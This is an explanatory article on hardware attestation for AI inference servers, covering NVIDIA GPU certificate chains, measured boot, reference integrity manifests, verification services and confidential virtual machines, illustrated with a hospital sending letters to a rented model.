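# Hardware Attestation for AI Inference: GPU Model, Driver Version, Firmware Measurements and Trusted Execution Status

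## What an attestation record for AI inference contains

Hardware attestation gives a remote party signed evidence of what a computer is and what state it is in. A chip in the machine takes cryptographic fingerprints of the firmware it runs and signs them with a secret key that its manufacturer built in. The remote party can then check the signature and compare the fingerprints with the ones the manufacturer published. For AI, the machine is usually a server with GPUs, the processors that do most of a model's arithmetic. NVIDIA, which makes many of these GPUs, describes the purpose of attestation as proving that a GPU is genuine and runs authentic NVIDIA firmware. Attestation matters most for inference, the use of a trained model to answer requests, because inference often runs on hardware that belongs to someone else.

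Suppose a hospital sends a patient's letter to a language model and asks for a summary. The company that offers the model may well not own the computer it runs on. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), describes the common arrangement, in which the company rents accelerators from a cloud such as AWS, Azure or Google Cloud and controls the software, but has no physical control of the servers or the links between chips. The letter is then held in the memory of a machine that neither the hospital nor the model company can physically inspect.

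The model company knows little more about that machine than the hospital does. According to Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, the provider reports a model name, a region and a price, and the renter has to decide whether to believe them. A dishonest provider could supply a different accelerator from the one named, move the job to another machine, misstate the location, or present another machine's evidence as its own. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's technology for protected virtual machines, adds that a provider could run the job unencrypted while claiming otherwise, change the code before loading it, or run a different program. Without attestation, the customer cannot tell any of these from honest service.

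### The parts of the server

The server has a CPU, the general-purpose processor, and one or more GPUs with their own memory. On a cloud machine, the cloud operator's software, called the hypervisor, divides the server into virtual machines, each of which behaves like a complete computer with its own operating system. The program that serves the language model runs inside one of these virtual machines, along with the kernel driver, the part of the operating system that controls the GPU. The kernel driver runs on the CPU, although people often describe it as part of the graphics card.

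Commands and data travel between the CPU and GPU over the PCIe link. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), a security study of NVIDIA's H100 data-centre GPU, treats this link as untrusted because whoever controls the host machine can watch or tamper with the traffic.

The GPU has its own small control processors, which run firmware, the low-level software that operates the device. Some of this firmware, the VBIOS, is stored in flash memory on the GPU board, and the rest comes with the driver package. At start-up, the kernel driver sends the GPU firmware images for one of these processors, the GPU System Processor (GSP), and the GPU checks NVIDIA's signatures on them before running them. A driver update therefore usually changes software on both the CPU and the GPU, under a single version number.

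Ordinarily the hypervisor can read everything in a virtual machine's memory. A trusted execution environment (TEE) prevents this with hardware-enforced isolation, which keeps code and data out of reach of the machine's operator while they are in use. A virtual machine inside a CPU's TEE is called a confidential virtual machine (CVM), and the two main technologies for making one are Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the hardware encrypts the guest's memory with keys that the hypervisor and the host operating system never possess.

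A CVM alone does little for the hospital's letter. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) points out that a standard CVM protects only CPU memory, so the hypervisor can still access the GPU's memory, which holds the model weights and results. Code and data must also be unencrypted in that memory while the GPU computes. NVIDIA's GPU confidential computing mode, introduced with the Hopper generation that includes the H100, blocks the host from accessing the GPU's memory and protects traffic over the PCIe link. It works only together with a CVM.

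### Hashes, signatures, certificates and nonces

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, 256 bits in the widely used SHA-256. The same file always gives the same string, changing a single byte gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file that matches. When hardware hashes a firmware image or a configuration, the result is called a measurement. It is useful only to someone who can compare it with the reference value, which is the hash of the genuine file.

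A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The owner signs with the private key and keeps it secret, and anyone with the public key can check that the private key signed a given sequence of bytes. A valid signature rules out later tampering, but it doesn't show that the signed data was accurate.

The checker also needs to know whose public key it has. It learns this from a certificate, which is a signed statement that a certain key belongs to a certain holder. The key that signed the certificate has its own certificate, and this certificate chain continues up to a root that the checker already trusts. Gu and colleagues found five certificates in the H100's chain. The attestation and device identity certificates come from the GPU, while the provisioner, model and root certificates come from the kernel driver. Because a tampered driver could supply a false root, the checking software discards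 the driver's root certificate and uses its own copy.

A record with a valid signature could still be an old one, made when the machine was in a better state. To rule this out, the checker first sends a nonce, an unpredictable number, which the device signs along with its measurements. If the signed record contains the same nonce, the device signed it after the request. However, Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues note in *RFC 9334*, the Internet Engineering Task Force's architecture for remote attestation, that a device may collect values at boot and sign them much later, so the nonce doesn't show when the device took the measurements.

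### Attester, verifier and relying party

RFC 9334 is an informational document, not an internet standard, but its vocabulary is widely used. The attester produces evidence, a set of claims about itself. The verifier compares the evidence with reference values, applies a policy, and issues an attestation result. The relying party uses the result to decide what to do. It treats the attester as non-compliant until it receives an authentic result that satisfies its own policy.

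Intel (2026) describes these roles on a real GPU server. The attester consists of the host server, the GPU, and the application and its supporting software in the CVM. The verifiers are Intel's Trust Authority, which checks the CPU's evidence, and NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service, which checks the GPU's. The relying party could be the hospital, or a service that holds the decryption key for the model weights.

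Birkholz and colleagues describe two routes by which evidence can reach the verifier. In the passport model, the server sends its evidence to the verifier, gets back a result, and shows that result to whoever asks. In the background-check model, the server gives its raw evidence to the relying party, who passes it on to a verifier. The hospital, as the relying party, has more control in the background-check model because it chooses the verifier and can send its own nonce. The passport model takes less work because one result can serve many customers.

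NVIDIA makes the GPU, puts the identity key in it, publishes the reference values, and runs the service that compares the GPU's measurements with them. RFC 9334 allows one organisation to hold several roles, but a hospital that accepts the result is trusting NVIDIA at every step. The RFC distinguishes trust, which is a choice one party makes, from trustworthiness, which is a quality of the other system. Attestation gives the hospital information about the system's trustworthiness, but the hospital still has to decide whether to trust it.

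### The four fields and why anyone wants them

A record of the hardware behind an AI answer usually centres on four things: the GPU model, the driver version, the firmware measurements and the TEE status. ("GPU model" means the type of chip. None of the four identifies the language model.)

The GPU model matters for billing, since a provider could charge for one accelerator and run the job on a cheaper one, and for anyone who wants to check an answer by recomputing it. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of multiplying two short lists of numbers whose exact product is 0.002. An NVIDIA A100 returns 0.0020 and an L40S returns 0, because the order in which a chip adds and rounds affects the result. The example is a little awkward, as the paper later finds that the two chips' generations share the same arithmetic structure, but its method does reproduce a GPU's matrix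 multiplications bit for bit on a CPU, and requires only knowing which GPU did the work. Without that knowledge, an auditor cannot easily tell a harmless rounding difference from the effect of a provider secretly serving a smaller model.

The driver version matters because the kernel driver handles data before encryption and sets up the protected session with the GPU. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* gives this as the reason to insist on an official NVIDIA driver. Customers can also use the version number to look up known flaws.

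Google Cloud also recommends checking the VBIOS version for potential vulnerabilities. A version number only names a release, so firmware measurements add a hash that identifies the actual bytes. This matters when the operator is the adversary. The threat model in Gu and colleagues' study includes a host administrator who flashes the VBIOS or updates the GPU's firmware. Such an administrator would be unlikely to give the altered image an accurate version number.

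TEE status indicates whether the cloud operator could have read the letter, which is the hospital's most pressing question. It is independent of the other fields. NVIDIA's attestation software works on GPUs with or without confidential computing, so a record may show a genuine GPU with correct firmware even though the host can read the prompt. Intel warns that a GPU is not a complete TEE and needs the CVM beside it, so the status depends on evidence from both the CPU and the GPU.

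### Reported, signed, or issued by a verifier

The same value, such as driver version 590.48.01, can enter a record by very different routes. On any server with NVIDIA GPUs, an administrator can read the driver version by running NVIDIA's management tool, nvidia-smi. NVIDIA's manual defines this field as the version of the installed kernel mode driver. The tool also prints the GPU's official product name, VBIOS version and GSP firmware version. It gets much of this information from a software library, NVML. An administrator can falsify the output by replacing the library or by having a script of the same name run in place of the tool. In the hospital's case, the administrator may work for the model company rather than the cloud provider, and a CVM does not protect against someone who manages the system from inside it.

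This is easy to do, and there are legitimate reasons for it. NVIDIA's *Fake GPU Operator (Development / Testing)* explains how to simulate GPUs on machines without them, so developers can test scheduling software. HAMi's *Lab 5*, an exercise from an open-source GPU-sharing project, sets up a fake node with eight A100s and driver version 550.163.01, and the cluster software lists a GPU as present.

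Others have faked GPUs for money. The company io.net rewards people who connect their GPUs to its computing network. The Block's *Solana-based DePIN io.net CEO claims network was attacked in detailed postmortem* reports that in April 2024 io.net's chief executive, Ahmad Shadid, described a spike of about 1.8 million fake GPUs trying to join. The figure is Shadid's own, and he gave it while answering critics who doubted how many real GPUs the network had. Still, the incident is a reason not to rely on software reports when counting hardware.

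In an attestation report, the same driver version, 590.48.01, is covered by the GPU's signature, which is made with a key derived from the secret in its silicon. The report contains the driver and VBIOS identifiers and 64 measurement records. If an administrator edits the version number in the report, the signature no longer matches. An early version of NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, which lists what the company's verifiers check, includes a comparison of the driver version in the signed report with the one the system reports, so a number altered on the system side would show up as a mismatch. However, according to an answer in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, the GPU signs measurements of the firmware that the driver loaded, and NVIDIA's attestation does not check the kernel driver directly.

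Many rented GPUs, especially consumer cards, offer no signed report. Alpay and Alpay wrote their paper for people who rent these GPUs, who can only time the chip's memory accesses and infer the type of chip from the pattern.

The driver version can also come from a verifier. Intel's documentation includes a sample attestation token, which is a result signed by the verifier rather than the GPU. It lists driver version 590.48.01, hardware model GB100 and a measurement result of "success". The GPU could not have determined that result itself, because it only produces hashes and has no list of the correct ones. A relying party that accepts the token has only one signature to check, but it depends on the verifier having used sound reference values and a sensible policy.

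| Field | What nvidia-smi prints | What the hardware signs | What a verifier issues (Intel's sample) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU model | Official product name | A report that chains to the chip's identity certificate and NVIDIA's root | GB100 |
| Driver version | Version of the installed kernel driver | Driver identifier, plus hashes of driver-loaded firmware | 590.48.01 |
| Firmware | VBIOS and GSP firmware versions | VBIOS identifier and hashes | VBIOS 97.00.D9.00.35, measurement result "success" |
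| TEE status | Answer to a confidential-computing query | A CPU quote (the CPU's signed evidence about the CVM) and the GPU's report | One token with a CPU part and a GPU part |

In practice, records mix these sources. Google Cloud's data format for NVIDIA attestation stores the driver version as plain text in one field and the raw attestation report in another. The plain text may well be correct, but the GPU's signature covers only the report, so a customer who wants the signed driver version has to read it from the report.

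## How GPUs came to sign their own state, 2018 to 2023

GPUs gained the ability to sign such a report only recently. NVIDIA says its H100 was the first GPU to support confidential computing, and early customers could try the feature from July 2023. Academic groups had been working on the problem since 2018 without access to the chips' internals. Several of their ideas also appear in NVIDIA's design, but the groups could not build a complete solution because only the manufacturer can put a secret key into a GPU's silicon.

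### Three attempts from outside

In *Graviton*, Volos, Vaswani and Bruno (2018) assumed an attacker who controls all the software on the server, including the GPU driver, and has physical access to the hardware. On an ordinary GPU, the driver decides which program gets which part of the GPU's memory, so a hostile driver can map a victim's data into the attacker's own program. Graviton gives final control over memory to the command processor, the GPU unit that receives commands and passes them to the rest of the chip. The driver still proposes where data should go, but only the command processor can write the tables that assign memory, and it rejects any change that would give one user's protected memory to another.

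Graviton's attestation scheme is much like the one in today's GPUs. The manufacturer burns a secret endorsement key into the chip's fuses, which can be written only once. At every boot the GPU generates a new attestation key pair and signs the public key with the endorsement key. The driver then gets a certificate for that public key from an authority that holds the manufacturer's list of public endorsement keys. When an application opens a protected session, the GPU returns a signed quote containing the firmware version, a flag that shows whether debugging is on, and the session's encryption key, encrypted so that only that application can read it. Because one signature covers both the firmware version and the session key, the application can check that its session is with the GPU that produced the quote.

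No NVIDIA GPU of the time had this hardware, so Volos and colleagues ran their software on ordinary NVIDIA Titan cards and imitated the missing functions with interrupts that handed the work to the host CPU. They measured a slowdown of 17 to 33 per cent, mostly from encryption. This is a useful estimate of how much the design would slow a GPU, but it provides little evidence of whether a real chip built this way would resist attack.

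*Heterogeneous Isolated Execution for Commodity GPUs* (Jang, Tang and colleagues, 2019) presents HIX, a system that leaves the GPU unmodified and changes the hardware and software around it. HIX moves the GPU driver out of the operating system and into an enclave, a protected region of memory that Intel's SGX technology creates for a single program. SGX is an older relative of TDX, which protects a whole virtual machine. Modified PCIe hardware and memory management stop the operating system from rerouting the GPU's traffic or addressing the GPU directly. When the enclave starts, it resets the GPU and measures the GPU's BIOS in case someone has altered it.

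HIX therefore had a GPU firmware measurement in 2019, but the CPU took it, and the unmodified GPU signed nothing. Leaving the GPU unmodified also meant giving up any defence against physical attacks, such as injecting packets on the PCIe link or reading the GPU's memory. Jang and colleagues openly accepted this trade-off. In return, the approach should carry over to other accelerators that use the same kind of link. Like Graviton's prototype, theirs emulated the modified hardware and used a real GPU, with an average slowdown of 26 per cent on a standard set of benchmarks. Gu and colleagues also point to separate research on confidential computing for IPUs and NPUs, two other types of AI chip, where researchers generally have more freedom to change the hardware.

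*SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022) needed no new hardware, and its prototype ran on an A100, the data-centre GPU that preceded the H100. A program in an SGX enclave on the same server sends the GPU a function that computes a checksum over its own code, starting from random challenges. The enclave checks both the checksum and the time it took. An attacker who has altered the function can still produce the right checksum by keeping a clean copy of the code and redirecting every read to it, but the redirection takes time. The function makes this delay easier to detect by occupying all the GPU's processors and as many registers as it can, so any extra work spills into slower memory, where an access takes 30 clock cycles instead of 4. If the right checksum arrives in time, the enclave and the GPU set up a shared key and the real computation can start.

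The timing argument works only if the enclave has the GPU model, number of cores and clock speed in advance. Ivanov and colleagues assume that it does, although this information includes one of the main things a customer wants to find out. The checker also has to sit in the same machine as the GPU, and the function has to run on the fastest GPU there, since an attacker could otherwise use a faster one to do the extra work within the time limit. The GPU driver remains outside the enclave, and Ivanov and colleagues assume that it is trustworthy. SAGE does not depend on a secret inside the chip, which they count as a strength because attackers have extracted such secrets before.

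### What NVIDIA had to add

According to NVIDIA, its data-centre GPUs have authenticated their start-up firmware since the Volta-generation V100. The next two generations, Turing and Ampere, added encrypted firmware, a way to revoke old versions, and countermeasures against fault injection, in which an attacker physically disturbs a chip so that it makes a mistake such as skipping a check. Hopper added measured boot and an on-chip root of trust, a component that the rest of the system relies on and that nothing beneath it can check.

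*Hopper Confidential Computing* (Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, 2023), a joint talk by NVIDIA and Microsoft, describes an intermediate product, a limited preview on Microsoft's Azure cloud that used the A100 from spring 2022. The preview protected data on the GPU but not code, and the virtual machine around it was not a confidential VM. The talk compares the A100 with the H100 and rates the A100's GPU attestation as partial.

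NVIDIA's GPUs use both secure boot and measured boot. Secure boot prevents the GPU from running firmware that lacks NVIDIA's signature, while measured boot also records a hash of the firmware that ran. A remote party can use the hash to distinguish the current firmware from a two-year-old version with a known vulnerability. A signature check alone can't do this because NVIDIA signed both versions, and the GPU will still run the old one until NVIDIA revokes it.

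### The boot sequence

The host's operator first chooses the GPU's confidential computing mode by writing a setting to memory on the GPU board and resetting the GPU. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud explain that changing the mode requires another reset, and that every reset wipes the GPU's memory and session keys. After the reset, the GPU's firmware sets up its firewalls before enabling the PCIe link.

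Several small processors take part in the boot. An NVIDIA engineer gives their order in the developer forum thread *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller physically the same thing?*: an external root-of-trust chip, if the board has one, then the Foundation Security Processor (FSP), the GSP, and the Secure Processor, known as SEC2. The last three are all on the GPU chip. Gu and colleagues reconstructed the details by monitoring the kernel driver as it brought up an H100, and their account largely agrees with the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*. Put together, the sequence looks like this:

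1. The external chip, where there is one, starts first. It controls the flash memory on the board, and it authenticates and loads the FSP's firmware.
2. The FSP starts from code in read-only memory, which nobody can change after manufacture, and authenticates the same firmware a second time. It finishes before the kernel driver loads.
3. The kernel driver copies two firmware images for the GSP into ordinary, unprotected system memory. One is a loader called the FMC, and the other is the main firmware, called GSP-RM. The driver then sends the FSP a message with the loader's address, its SHA-384 hash, a signature and a public key.
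4. The FSP copies the loader, checks the signature and starts it.
5. The loader copies GSP-RM into the GPU's own memory, checks that it is authentic and starts it.
6. The GSP starts SEC2. This handover happens inside the chip, and Gu and colleagues could not observe it.

The firmware images sit in unprotected memory, where the host can alter them, but the loader and the main firmware are each checked after they are copied, so an altered image fails. According to NVIDIA's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), hardware mechanisms prevent anyone from modifying the firmware once it has loaded, until the next reset.

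The public key reaches the FSP in the same message as the signature, so the signature check works only if the FSP can confirm that the key is NVIDIA's. Otherwise an attacker could sign a malicious loader and enclose a matching key. The chip presumably holds something to compare the key with, since NVIDIA states that only firmware it has signed will run, but the kernel documentation does not describe that step.

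On Hopper, the driver waits for the FSP and sends one message. This sequence is simpler than the one on Ampere, where the driver itself had to extract code from the VBIOS and steer several stages through SEC2 and the GSP.

### Two keys and five certificates

NVIDIA burns a unique private key, the device identity key, into the fuses of every H100 and keeps the matching public key for the device's certificate. For Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, NVIDIA states that it never exposes the private key to software, firmware or the host. Attestation depends on this secrecy because anyone who copied a GPU's key could sign reports in that GPU's name and falsely report its firmware. Customers cannot directly confirm NVIDIA's statement.

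The H100 signs its reports with an attestation key that is separate from its identity key. According to Gu and colleagues, it derives this key pair from its fused secret and the measurements of certain firmware. The same GPU with the same firmware should derive the same key again, and a change to that firmware produces a different one. The identity key then signs a certificate for the attestation key, so the H100 can certify its own key. In Graviton, the attestation key was new at every boot and an outside authority had to certify it.

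Using two keys limits the damage from a firmware bug. If a flawed version leaks its attestation key, updating that firmware gives the GPU a new key, whereas a leaked identity key would stay in the fuses for the life of the chip. A remote party still needs the hashes to know which firmware is running, because the GPU can derive and certify a key under any firmware that passes its signature checks.

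Those hashes can appear in the certificates as well as in the report. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes this arrangement for BlueField-3, a network card with its own processors. One of the card's certificates contains a single hash of the hardware configuration and the first piece of changeable firmware, and the next contains a hash of the firmware that runs afterwards. The card signs its measurements with the private key for the second of these certificates.

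On the H100, the five certificates described earlier connect the attestation key to NVIDIA. The identity key signs the attestation certificate, and NVIDIA's provisioning authority signs the device identity certificate, which identifies one GPU. The provisioner and model certificates link that authority to NVIDIA's root. A counterfeit GPU that generates its own keys breaks the chain at the device identity certificate, because NVIDIA's authority never signed one for it.

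### A request, from nonce to signature

Suppose the hospital from the previous section wants a report on the GPU that will summarise its letters. The kernel driver inside the CVM has already opened a session with the GPU using the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry standard for devices to prove their identity and report their measurements. The driver, as requester, and the GSP, as responder, carry out a Diffie-Hellman exchange, which lets two parties agree on a secret key even if others can read everything they send. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, this exchange happens before attestation.

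Checking software in the CVM now generates a nonce, or passes on one from the hospital, and requests a report through NVML, the management library. According to a user who traced this path in the forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, NVML passes the request to the kernel driver, which requests signed measurements from the GSP. The reply is an SPDM measurement message, which NVIDIA's verification tool treats as the attestation report. It returns through the driver and NVML to the checking software.

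The signature and the nonce stop the kernel driver from altering the report or substituting an old one, and NVIDIA's verifiers report the nonce check as a separate claim. The software also fetches the certificate chain, checks the report's signature with the public attestation key, and then compares the measurements with reference values. In confidential computing mode, programs written for CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for general computing on its GPUs, can run only after these steps succeed and the user marks the GPU as ready.

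Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud say that a user in the virtual machine can request a report at any time. Some measurements are taken at boot and stay the same for the session, while others can change as the GPU runs. Two genuine reports taken from the same GPU a few hours apart may therefore differ in some measurements.

### Which processor signs

Sources disagree about which processor does the signing. The NVIDIA engineer in the forum thread about SEC2 says it is the GSP, where one firmware partition handles SPDM messages and another signs them. Gu and colleagues found that NVIDIA's patents assign the job to SEC2, while the talk by Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud assigned it to the FSP. In their own paper, Gu and colleagues lean towards SEC2 when describing the processors, but they link the device identity certificate to the GSP's read-only boot code when describing the certificates. They suspect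 that NVIDIA has moved functions between processors as the architecture developed.

In the forum thread *About CE and SEC2*, a user who asked about SEC2 and the copy engine was told that these are internal names for parts of the chip, which NVIDIA does not document further.

The choice of processor hardly matters to the hospital, because all three sit on the same chip and run firmware that NVIDIA authenticates, and the hospital has to trust the whole chip anyway. Gu and colleagues conclude that the choice makes no difference to security, but they also found that the GSP takes messages only from the kernel driver, while ordinary user software can reach SEC2. That difference might matter to someone looking for flaws.

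### What the report contains

Each of the attestation report's 64 measurement records consists of a code for the measurement format, a size and a hash of one component. The driver and VBIOS versions are in a separate part that Gu and colleagues call an opaque data block, meaning that SPDM leaves its format to the manufacturer. The attestation key signs the records and this block together.

In slides from March 2023, Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud divide the measurements into groups. The slides predate the first release by a few months, so details may have changed since.

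| Group | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Static hardware configuration | Settings fixed at manufacture | Fuses for debugging, firmware revocation and confidential computing |
| VBIOS | Software in the flash memory on the board | Signatures of the firmware, tables of start-up settings |
| Driver-loaded firmware | Code from the driver package | Signatures of the code for the security processors |
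| Hardware initialisation | Settings made during boot | PCIe firewalls, state of the debug interfaces |
| Runtime state | Settings made by trusted GPU software | Production or development policy, isolation between TEEs |
| Dynamic state | Settings that drivers and other software program | Can change during a session |

NVIDIA chose a limited set of security-relevant components and settings for the GPU to hash. Hashing every register and all of the memory would be impractical, and nobody could publish reference values for so much changing data. A matching report therefore shows that the measured components and settings were as expected, but it does not show what the rest of the GPU was doing.

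According to the slides, the GPU also signs some information in readable form to help whoever checks the report, including the software versions, the exact product variant, the amount of protected memory and a log of events. Three of the four fields from the previous section can be read directly here. The GPU model appears as the product variant, backed by the certificate chain, and the driver and VBIOS versions appear as text. NVIDIA's examples for Hopper include driver 550.90.07 and VBIOS 96.00.9F.00.01. In the published examples, Hopper VBIOS versions begin with 96 and Blackwell versions with 97, so the version string also gives a hint about the chip.

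The report also records the confidential computing mode, which is the GPU's contribution to the TEE status. The mode can be off, on or "devtools", which is for developers who need to measure performance. Since the host sets the mode, customers can use this entry to check whether the host switched the protection on. A record should not count devtools as protected. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud describe it as having the protections off while the driver follows the same steps as in the "on" mode. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe the encryption as still active, with the performance counters open. Under either description, the GPU exposes more than it does in the "on" mode, and software that only checks whether the driver is using its confidential code paths could miss the difference.

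### Measurements without names

A GPU has no single firmware hash. The firmware in the VBIOS and the firmware from the driver package each have their own measurements, and other records describe fuses and settings. Two GPUs with the same VBIOS can differ in another record. Anyone documenting a GPU's state should keep the whole signed report, because a single hash covers only one component and the signature cannot be checked without the rest of the report.

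It is also hard to tell which component a given hash covers. Users who have opened NVIDIA's reference files report that the entries have index numbers and generic names such as Measurement_1. The groups on the 2023 slides give a rough idea of the contents, but the slides don't show which records belong to which group. In the forum thread about driver measurements, a user asked whether they could reproduce the values without querying a GPU. NVIDIA explained what the GPU signs but offered no method. In practice, a customer can check that a GPU's hashes match NVIDIA's, but cannot work out from the firmware files what the hashes should be.

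NVIDIA does publish this information for other products, including its ConnectX-8 network adapter, which has a table explaining each index. Index 1 holds the firmware version as a number, not a hash. Index 2 holds a hash of changeable firmware, and index 3 holds a hash of the server maker's firmware configuration. If a ConnectX-8 report fails at index 3, the operator knows to check that configuration, whereas an H100 operator gets only the index number and has to ask NVIDIA what it means.

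The H100's high-bandwidth memory has several channels. When one becomes faulty, a diagnostic procedure can permanently disable it by programming fuses, so the GPU can stay in service. This changes the hardware configuration and therefore the measurements. NVIDIA issued an advisory explaining that drivers before version r550.127.05 did not recognise the change as legitimate, and that repaired GPUs could fail attestation with a measurement mismatch error. NVIDIA stressed that this failure was not a security vulnerability, but an operator who saw only the error and an index number could not have told a repaired GPU from a compromised one.

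## How a verifier checks GPU evidence

The repaired H100s failed at the last step of attestation, when the verifier compared their hashes with NVIDIA's. Before that, a verifier must confirm that the report comes from a genuine GPU, that the GPU signed it in response to the current request, and that the reference values come from NVIDIA. NVIDIA's tools order these checks slightly differently, but the comparison comes last because a match is meaningful only if both the report and the reference values are authentic.

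### Certificates and revocation

The verifier starts with the GPU's certificate chain and rejects it unless it contains exactly five certificates. It confirms that the key in each certificate signed the one below it and that the chain ends at the copy of NVIDIA's root certificate that came with the verifier's software. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* lists a missing root file among the causes of failure and suggests reinstalling the software. If someone replaced the file with their own root, the verifier would accept a chain they had forged, so the file needs as much protection as the verifier itself.

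The attestation certificate also contains a firmware identifier (FWID), which must match the one in the report. The H100 derives its attestation key partly from firmware measurements, so a mismatch suggests that the certificate and the report come from different firmware states.

A chain can pass all of these checks even after NVIDIA has revoked one of its certificates, for example because a key leaked. NVIDIA therefore runs a revocation service that uses OCSP, a standard protocol for checking whether a certificate is still good. For each certificate, the service returns a signed answer of "good", "revoked" or "unknown". The verifier puts a fresh nonce in each query so that an operator can't save a "good" answer and replay it after the certificate is revoked. If the GPU's own chain contains a revoked certificate, NVIDIA recommends that the user stop using the device and replace it.

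When the verifier runs on a rented server, its revocation query travels over the cloud operator's network, and the operator can block it. If the verifier treated a missing reply as "good", the operator could hide any revocation. NVIDIA's remote service avoids this by returning an error code and an empty claim when a query fails.

### Signature and nonce

Next, the verifier checks the report's signature with the public key from the attestation certificate. A bad signature may indicate tampering, but NVIDIA also lists corruption and bugs in the device's software as possible causes, and suggests fetching a second report before raising an alert.

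The nonce in the report must equal the one in the request. NVIDIA's software requires a 32-byte nonce, which is long enough to make a repeat by chance very unlikely. It also matters who chooses the nonce. In CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), a security company's test of H100s on Google Cloud, the client chose the nonce for the CPU quote, but the server chose the one for the GPU report. This was reasonable because the client had already used the CPU quote to check the server. If the hospital accepted GPU reports from a server it had not checked, and the server chose its own nonces, the server could present an old report with its old nonce.

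### NVIDIA's reference manifests

The verifier compares the hashes in the GPU's report with the expected hashes in Reference Integrity Manifests (RIMs), which NVIDIA generates whenever it builds a driver or VBIOS. It needs two manifests for each GPU, one for the driver version and one for the VBIOS version, and downloads both from NVIDIA's RIM Service.

Each manifest has an identifier that includes the version it describes. The identifier for driver 535.104.05 on Hopper is NV_GPU_DRIVER_GH100_535.104.05, and the identifier of a VBIOS manifest ends in the VBIOS version without its dots. An IETF wiki page from April 2025 explains how to list all the identifiers and download any manifest. The service was open to anyone at that time, but NVIDIA later announced that users would need an API key from 15 August 2025, which they get by opening an account.

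The verifier uses the GPU's version numbers to pick the manifest, so it compares an old driver with the manifest for that old version. A GPU with two-year-old firmware can therefore pass, because its hashes match those for the version it reports. The match shows that the GPU loaded what NVIDIA released under that version number, and the relying party has to decide whether the version is recent enough. NVIDIA can also withdraw a version for everyone by revoking a certificate behind its manifest.

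GPU manifests are XML files in the SWID (software identification) tag format. The sample in NVIDIA's *Reference Integrity Measurements (RIM) Guide* describes driver 590.16 for the Blackwell chip GB100. It lists the chip and version, then numbered measurements, then NVIDIA's signature and four certificates. The measurements are 48-byte SHA-384 hashes. According to the IETF page, only the ConnectX-7 network adapter's manifest used a different format, the more compact CoRIM.

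The verifier authenticates a manifest in much the same way it authenticates the GPU. It checks that the file follows the expected schema, that its certificates lead to NVIDIA, that none of them has expired or been revoked, and that the signature is valid. It also checks that the version in the manifest matches the version on the GPU. Without this check, an attacker who controlled the download could substitute a genuine manifest from a different release.

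### Comparing the measurements

The two manifests share one set of index numbers. Each entry is flagged as active or inactive, and the inactive entries in NVIDIA's sample contain only zeros. For each active entry, the verifier compares the entry's hash with the measurement at the same index in the report. The format also includes a count of alternatives for entries with more than one acceptable hash.

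If both manifests have an active entry at the same index, the verifier can't determine which entry is correct, and attestation fails. The fault would be in NVIDIA's files, and NVIDIA suggests trying another driver or VBIOS version and reporting the problem.

According to NVIDIA, the comparison covers the groups of measurements in the 2023 slides, plus the signed opaque data. The name "driver RIM" is misleading because that manifest covers the firmware that the driver loads, not the kernel driver itself.

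A GPU fails the check if even one hash is wrong. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* lists possible causes ranging from incorrect settings to an altered device or "harmful activity". The user should reset the GPU, reload the driver and try again. If the mismatch persists, NVIDIA advises users to stop using the device and report it to the machine's owner. On a rented server, the owner may be the company the hospital wanted to check, so the hospital would do better to refuse the machine and keep the signed report.

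### Local verification and NVIDIA's remote service

NVIDIA offers two ways to run these checks. Its local verifier is a Python program, normally on the same machine as the GPU, that collects the evidence, downloads the manifests and revocation status, and does the comparison itself. The NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS) does the comparison in NVIDIA's cloud. The server sends NRAS its evidence and gets back an attestation token, which anyone can check with a public key that NVIDIA publishes.

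NVIDIA labels the remote option "Most Secure" in its documentation and discourages running the local verifier on its own in production. It recommends the attestation SDK, a library that can call either one.

Both options make similar checks, so the label is best read as indicating who could fake the result. The local verifier runs on the machine being checked, so a dishonest administrator could replace it with a program that always prints "success". To rely on its result, the hospital has to trust everything that could alter the verifier inside the CVM, and only a CPU quote and known software can justify that trust. An NRAS token doesn't have this weakness, because the server doesn't have NVIDIA's signing key.

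With NRAS, the hospital trusts NVIDIA both to publish correct manifests and to run the checks correctly. NVIDIA runs the service in an attested enclave, which offers some protection against NVIDIA's own administrators. The enclave probably uses Amazon's Nitro technology, because one of the service's error codes concerns a "Nitro attestation document".

CENSUS warns that if a client of Intel's Trust Authority doesn't compare the token with the original quote, its trust moves from the hardware to the online service. During its tests, CENSUS found and reported a bug in Intel's service that it considered non-malicious. The same reasoning applies to NRAS. A relying party that keeps only the token can't detect a mistake by the service. Keeping the signed report as well would let it check the report again later.

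A third route, for a relying party with some technical skill, is to verify the evidence itself. Google Cloud documents a tool, nvattest, that can save the GPU's evidence to a file and verify the file in a separate step. The hospital could choose the nonce, receive the file and run the verification on its own computer. It would then trust its own machine and software, along with NVIDIA's root, manifests and revocation responses. This is the background-check model with the hospital as its own verifier, and it seems the strongest of these arrangements for anyone able to maintain it.

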